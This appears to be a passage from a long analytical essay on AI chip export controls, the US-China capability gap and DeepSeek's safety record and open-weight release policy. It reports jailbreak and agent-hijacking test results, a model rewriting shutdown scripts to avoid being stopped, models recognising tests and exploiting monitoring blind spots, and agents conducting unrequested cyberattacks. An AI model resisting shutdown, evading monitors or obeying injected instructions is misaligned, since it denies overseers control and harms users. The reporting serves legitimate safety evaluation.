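American policy was inconsistent. Amodei wanted to ban the H20, a chip poor for training but good for running finished models. The Trump administration restricted it in April 2025 and reversed its decision in July. In December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much better chip. The head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office Brundage had hoped to strengthen, then pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

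Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the third quarter of 2026 but has since stopped shipping them. At the $20,000 per chip that Amodei's figures imply, those sales would amount to about 120,000 chips, or fewer if Nvidia charged more. Half that number would still exceed the entire fleet DeepSeek reportedly had in 2025.

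Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries, a gap that TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. Amodei had told Schneider that this was less urgent, because the United States could cut off access at any time, but that someone would have to stop it at scale. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule meant to stop it. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also requires new licences for advanced chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion.

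Johnson also mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed, with some of the chips possibly ending up in China. If a large share did, Amodei was too confident that trade on this scale is hard to hide.

### The gap in 2026

In January 2025 Amodei thought V3 was close to American models that were seven to ten months older. In November 2026 he wrote that American companies were "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Both are rough estimates by an interested party, but they don't show the widening gap that Hammond had forecast. The controls may still have had an effect, since China might have caught up without them and the US government had loosened them for part of the period.

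Distillation may also have kept the gap small. A company that trains on a stronger model's answers gets some of the benefit of another company's chips without owning them. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on a large scale. Amodei had taken no position on such accusations in 2025, but he told ChinaTalk that distilled models tend to share the original's mannerisms and that he hoped for a statistical test that could detect this. Chip controls don't stop distillation, so they can preserve a lead only if companies also protect their models' outputs.

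Evidence from Anthropic complicates the argument about compute. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter per token), V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24, so 10^26 is about thirty V3 runs. At DeepSeek's rental price, that would cost roughly $170 million, far less than the billions of dollars per model that Amodei had expected. With 50,000 chips as good as the H800, a developer could do that much training in about ten weeks.

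Although one training run at that scale does not need millions of chips, Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, a company with the same labour as another but a tenth of the research compute would advance about 35% as fast. If that is roughly right, controls slow a rival's research considerably, but published methods and distillation can offset some of that slowdown.

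In December 2026, with a year left in Amodei's forecast, it was still unclear whether the world would become unipolar or bipolar. China was close behind the US, which looks more like the start of a bipolar world.

### Whether anyone spent the lead on caution

By September 2026, Amodei wanted to slow down AI development because AI had begun to speed it up and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) kept export controls in the plan and still rejected a complete pause, partly because he thought authoritarian states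 must not build powerful AI first.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Six weeks is about 12% to 23% of a lead of six to twelve months, which is fairly close to the 25% in Amodei's 2025 example of six months out of two years. The delay itself is much shorter than six months, though, and one commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic was just between training runs.

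The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's other research would continue. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) adds that this is probably a slight underestimate. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. If Anthropic kept this wait in place while AI research became automated, the group expects that full automation of that research would come about two weeks later.

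The delay is some evidence that a leading company will give up time for safety, but only weak evidence that chip controls made this possible, because Anthropic's nearest rivals are American. Amodei wrote that they are rarely more than a few months apart, and export controls do not hold any of them back. He had told Schneider in 2025 that a law could bind them all, and he proposed one in his second essay. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the United States was far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. He also supported the three chip bills Amodei backed, based on what he knew of them, but objected that Anthropic was still racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same.

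Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any lead the United States has over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China were determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down too.

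## What tests found about R1's refusals, and why open weights made them matter more

DeepSeek published no safety test results when it released R1, so the first results came from outsiders, who used two kinds of prompt. Plain requests are undisguised requests for something harmful, and they test whether a model refuses a user who makes no effort to get around its safeguards. Altered prompts put the same requests in a form meant to defeat the safeguards, and they test how well the model resists a determined user. A model can do well on plain requests and badly on altered prompts, so a single figure for its "safety" can be misleading.

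### What fifty prompts can show

At the end of January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that R1 had given harmful answers to all 50 of their altered prompts. They reported attack success rates of 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview.

Fifty prompts is a small sample. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 50 successes out of 50 is *p*^50, which is below 5% when *p* is less than about 0.942. The result therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that R1's true rate for prompts of this kind was above about 94%, but not that R1 would never refuse one.

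The test also doesn't show that R1 was worse than Llama, which gave harmful answers to 48 prompts, only two fewer than R1. If either model was equally likely to do worse on each of those two prompts, the same model would do worse on both half the time. The gap between R1 and o1-preview is real, though. o1-preview gave 13 harmful answers, which puts its true rate between roughly 15% and 40%.

Cisco sells products that protect AI systems, so it benefits when people think models are insecure. But its comparison also reflected badly on Meta, an American company. Meta's Llama also has open weights and came out six months before R1, so weak resistance to altered prompts was not unique to DeepSeek.

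### Plain requests

R1 stood out more on plain requests. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave several models 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts, and used an automatic classifier to judge the answers. R1 answered 30.0% of the requests harmfully, and V3 18.0%. Two much smaller Western models, Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, answered 13.5% and 0.5% harmfully. The numbers of requests and harmful answers below are calculated from the paper's percentages for each category.

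| Category | Requests | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 28 | 13 (46.4%) | 1 (3.6%) |
| Cybercrime | 40 | 17 (42.5%) | 14 (35.0%) |
| Misinformation | 34 | 20 (58.8%) | 17 (50.0%) |
| Illegal activity | 58 | 7 (12.1%) | 2 (3.4%) |
| General harm | 21 | 2 (9.5%) | 1 (4.8%) |
| Harassment | 19 | 1 (5.3%) | 1 (5.3%) |
| All | 200 | 60 (30.0%) | 36 (18.0%) |

R1 gave 24 more harmful answers than V3, and half of that difference came from the chemical and biological category. That category includes illegal drugs, so the 46.4% rate covers more than weapons. The classifier measured only whether an answer was harmful, and nobody checked whether the instructions would work.

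Both models were trained from the same base model, so the difference must come from what DeepSeek did afterwards. Marjanović and colleagues wrote that R1 had not had extensive safety training. DeepSeek later described some safety training, which used a reward model trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. Either this was too little, or the training in reasoning undid part of it.

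Altered prompts nearly erased the differences between the models. The attack success rate was 72.5% for R1, 66.0% for V3, 76.0% for the small Llama and 73.0% for Gemma, which had refused almost every unaltered prompt.

### DeepSeek's own figures

The first version of the R1 paper, in January 2025, had no safety report. DeepSeek first included one in the peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which *Nature* published on 17 September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company added safety details in response to reviewers' comments. At least some of the report's comparisons were made after R1's release, because they use scores that DeepSeek looked up in April 2025.

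For its main test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, making 1,120 in all. GPT-4o marked each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. The company then repeated the test with altered prompts. These are the results in the revised *DeepSeek-R1*:

| Model | Unsafe answers, plain | Refusals, plain | Unsafe answers, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
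| R1 without server-side filter | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% |
| V3 without filter | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% |

DeepSeek rounds the filtered R1's 8.5% to "around 10%" and ranks it with o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That ranking is fair on plain requests, though the filter achieves it by refusing about five times as often. On altered prompts, R1 with the filter did better than any of the American models, but without it R1 did far worse than any of them.

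The American figures include the effect of any filters those companies run, so comparing them with unfiltered R1 means comparing complete services with a bare model. This can't fully explain R1's 85.9%, because V3 scored 36.4%, also without a filter. Marjanović and colleagues found a much smaller gap between R1 and V3 on altered prompts, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the prompts.

DeepSeek also tested R1 on HarmBench. Without the filter, R1 answered safely only 35% of the time, which the company blamed largely on copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. Marjanović and colleagues left out the copyright questions and found that 30% of R1's answers were harmful, compared with the 65% implied by DeepSeek's score. Their result supports DeepSeek's explanation, although the two tests used different judges.

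### Testers with something to gain

In February 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk about another test, in which Anthropic checks whether models will produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find through Google or in textbooks. He said R1 had done worse than basically any other model the company had tested and had nothing at all to block such answers. He did not think R1 was dangerous in this way yet, but he thought models might become so later that year or the next, and he urged DeepSeek to take the problem seriously.

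He gave no figures, so nobody outside Anthropic could check the result, and he was talking about a competitor. But his claim that R1 wasn't yet dangerous didn't help his company, and his description of weak refusals fits what Marjanović and colleagues found.

On 30 September 2025, the US government published its own evaluation, by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, an update of R1, was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested. It still complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI altered them using a common method, compared with 8% for American models.

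CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, they sent phishing emails and stole login details. Even users with no harmful purpose are therefore at risk, since an attacker could turn their agent against them.

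The Commerce Department was promoting American AI at the time. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI also chose American models released months after R1, including GPT-5, so the gap between 94% and 8% partly reflects progress during 2025.

DeepSeek had the opposite interest, so its own figure of 85.9% is the hardest to dismiss. It makes CAISI's 94% believable for a model without a filter. The 4.3% DeepSeek measured with the filter deserves more caution, because a low figure benefits the company.

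### Why open weights raise the stakes

People who download R1 don't get the filter. DeepSeek advises developers to build a similar one but can't force them to. In DeepSeek's table, the figures that apply to a locally run copy are 25.2% and 85.9%.

Users can also remove the safeguards in the weights. DeepSeek acknowledges in the *Nature* paper's ethics statement that further training of a public model could compromise its built-in protections. Someone who does this doesn't need altered prompts. A company can fix a hosted model, ban a user or shut down the service, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

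Better refusals would therefore have helped less than the test results suggest. They would have stopped casual misuse and made R1 safer for businesses that installed it unmodified, but they would not have stopped a skilled person with bad intentions. The main protection against such a person is that the model lacks the knowledge to be much help, so Amodei's judgement that R1 was not yet dangerous matters more than its poor result on his test.

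That protection weakens as models improve. Mowshowitz objected in January 2025 that DeepSeek meant to build AGI and publish it openly, with no visible plan for what would happen then. If he was right, releasing the fairly harmless R1 set a precedent that the company might follow with a dangerous model.

In their Just Security article, Heim and Pilz raised a different worry, that a Chinese model might contain a backdoor, which is behaviour its developer has trained it to show only in response to a particular trigger. A business could test such a model thoroughly and never meet the trigger. Publishing the weights lets outsiders search for backdoors, but no one can yet interpret billions of parameters well enough to rule them out. The worry was about what widespread use of Chinese models might make possible, and such use was growing. According to NIST, downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by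 nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025.

### The case for openness

DeepSeek argues that open weights speed up research and innovation and let outsiders examine how a model behaves. Organisations can keep their data on their own machines and adapt a model to their defences. They also depend less on any single company, which could cut them off if it failed or changed its policy.

R1 offers some support for this. Marjanović and colleagues could study its reasoning in detail because DeepSeek let users read it, whereas OpenAI hid o1's. Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. He told Scientific American that it becomes very hard to judge whether such systems pose risks without a norm of sharing much of the process publicly.

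But much of this scrutiny doesn't require open weights. Anyone can send test prompts to a hosted model, and a company can show the model's reasoning or submit a paper for peer review without releasing the weights. The weights are essential mainly for studying a model's inner workings and for testing it without needing the developer's permission.

A company can also publish its models' weights without being open about their risks. In September 2025, DIGITIMES relayed a *South China Morning Post* report that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated its systems for frontier risks. The report relied on unnamed sources, and details of the evaluation's scope and timing were unavailable.

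The argument about defence depends on who benefits more from a given model. Defenders and attackers can both use an open model to find weaknesses in software, whether to repair or exploit them. A similar balance is harder to see in biology, where a defender may need years to develop and distribute a vaccine. So a developer could reasonably publish a model that is good at programming but withhold one that is good at designing pathogens.

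### Later models and the shutdown test

DeepSeek's safeguards were still weak in May 2026. That month, the research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that attackers with little skill could get past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98–100% of the time. The tests covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism.

AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that by autumn a Chinese safety group had found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones. But the model could still switch off a program meant to stop it. It could also exploit blind spots in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions on long tasks.

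DeepSeek then commissioned an evaluation from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. Concordia designed and ran the tests, agreed its fee in advance and gave DeepSeek no power to change the findings. It published the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) on its website on 26 November, although some Chinese press reports give the 25th.

The model prevented its own shutdown by rewriting shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases without external guardrails and in 12% with them. It was released some nineteen months after R1, so these figures do not measure R1's behaviour. Concordia AI also found that the model often identified the shutdown test as a test, and advised caution in interpreting the results. A model might behave better or worse in a test it has identified than in real use.

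Altered prompts lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk, and guardrails raised them by 18 to 47 points. Concordia still judged the model much safer than its April predecessor. It also found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models, but warned that this did not necessarily mean a lower risk in use, especially when people run the weights without guardrails.

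### The policy of 3 December 2026

A week later DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing "systemic" risks. It covers four areas:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological risks
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving people on a large scale
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model

In each area, DeepSeek tests what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. According to Zhao Pengchao (2026) in the *Beijing News*, DeepSeek repeats the tests without service-level filters for any model whose weights it plans to publish. This addresses the main problem with judging R1 by its app.

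DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models, and assigns it to a tier in each area separately. Cheng Qian (2026), writing for the technology outlet Zhidongxi, sets out the tiers:

| Tier | Where the model stands | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard evaluation |
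| L2 | Level with or above that model, but below the frontier | Analysis against "red lines", strict safeguards (preferably ones that survive release), tests without filters, and approval by an ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | The same kind of analysis, with a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026) explains that hosting a model and publishing its weights now need separate approvals. DeepSeek could therefore offer a powerful model through its app but keep the weights private, which it did not do with R1. DeepSeek promises not to go ahead with a release if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable.

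This partly answers Mowshowitz, but the commitment has large gaps. The lowest tier, L1, has no fixed ceiling. If another company publishes the weights of a more dangerous model, DeepSeek can release anything below that level as L1. The rationale is that a release adds little risk when something worse is already available, but if several companies reason this way, each release makes the next easier to justify. Based on Concordia's findings about its capabilities, V4 Pro 0813 would probably count as L1 throughout, despite the shutdown results.

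L3 isn't a ban either, since DeepSeek decides how large the safety margin must be and records it internally. The ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and it can invite outside experts. Liu Xiaojie (2026), writing for the business outlet Yicai, doubted that AI companies would strictly enforce rules they had written for themselves when safety conflicted with commercial interests.

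DeepSeek promises to follow public reports and research about a model after releasing it, and to accept feedback. It may learn of a danger that way, but it cannot withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.
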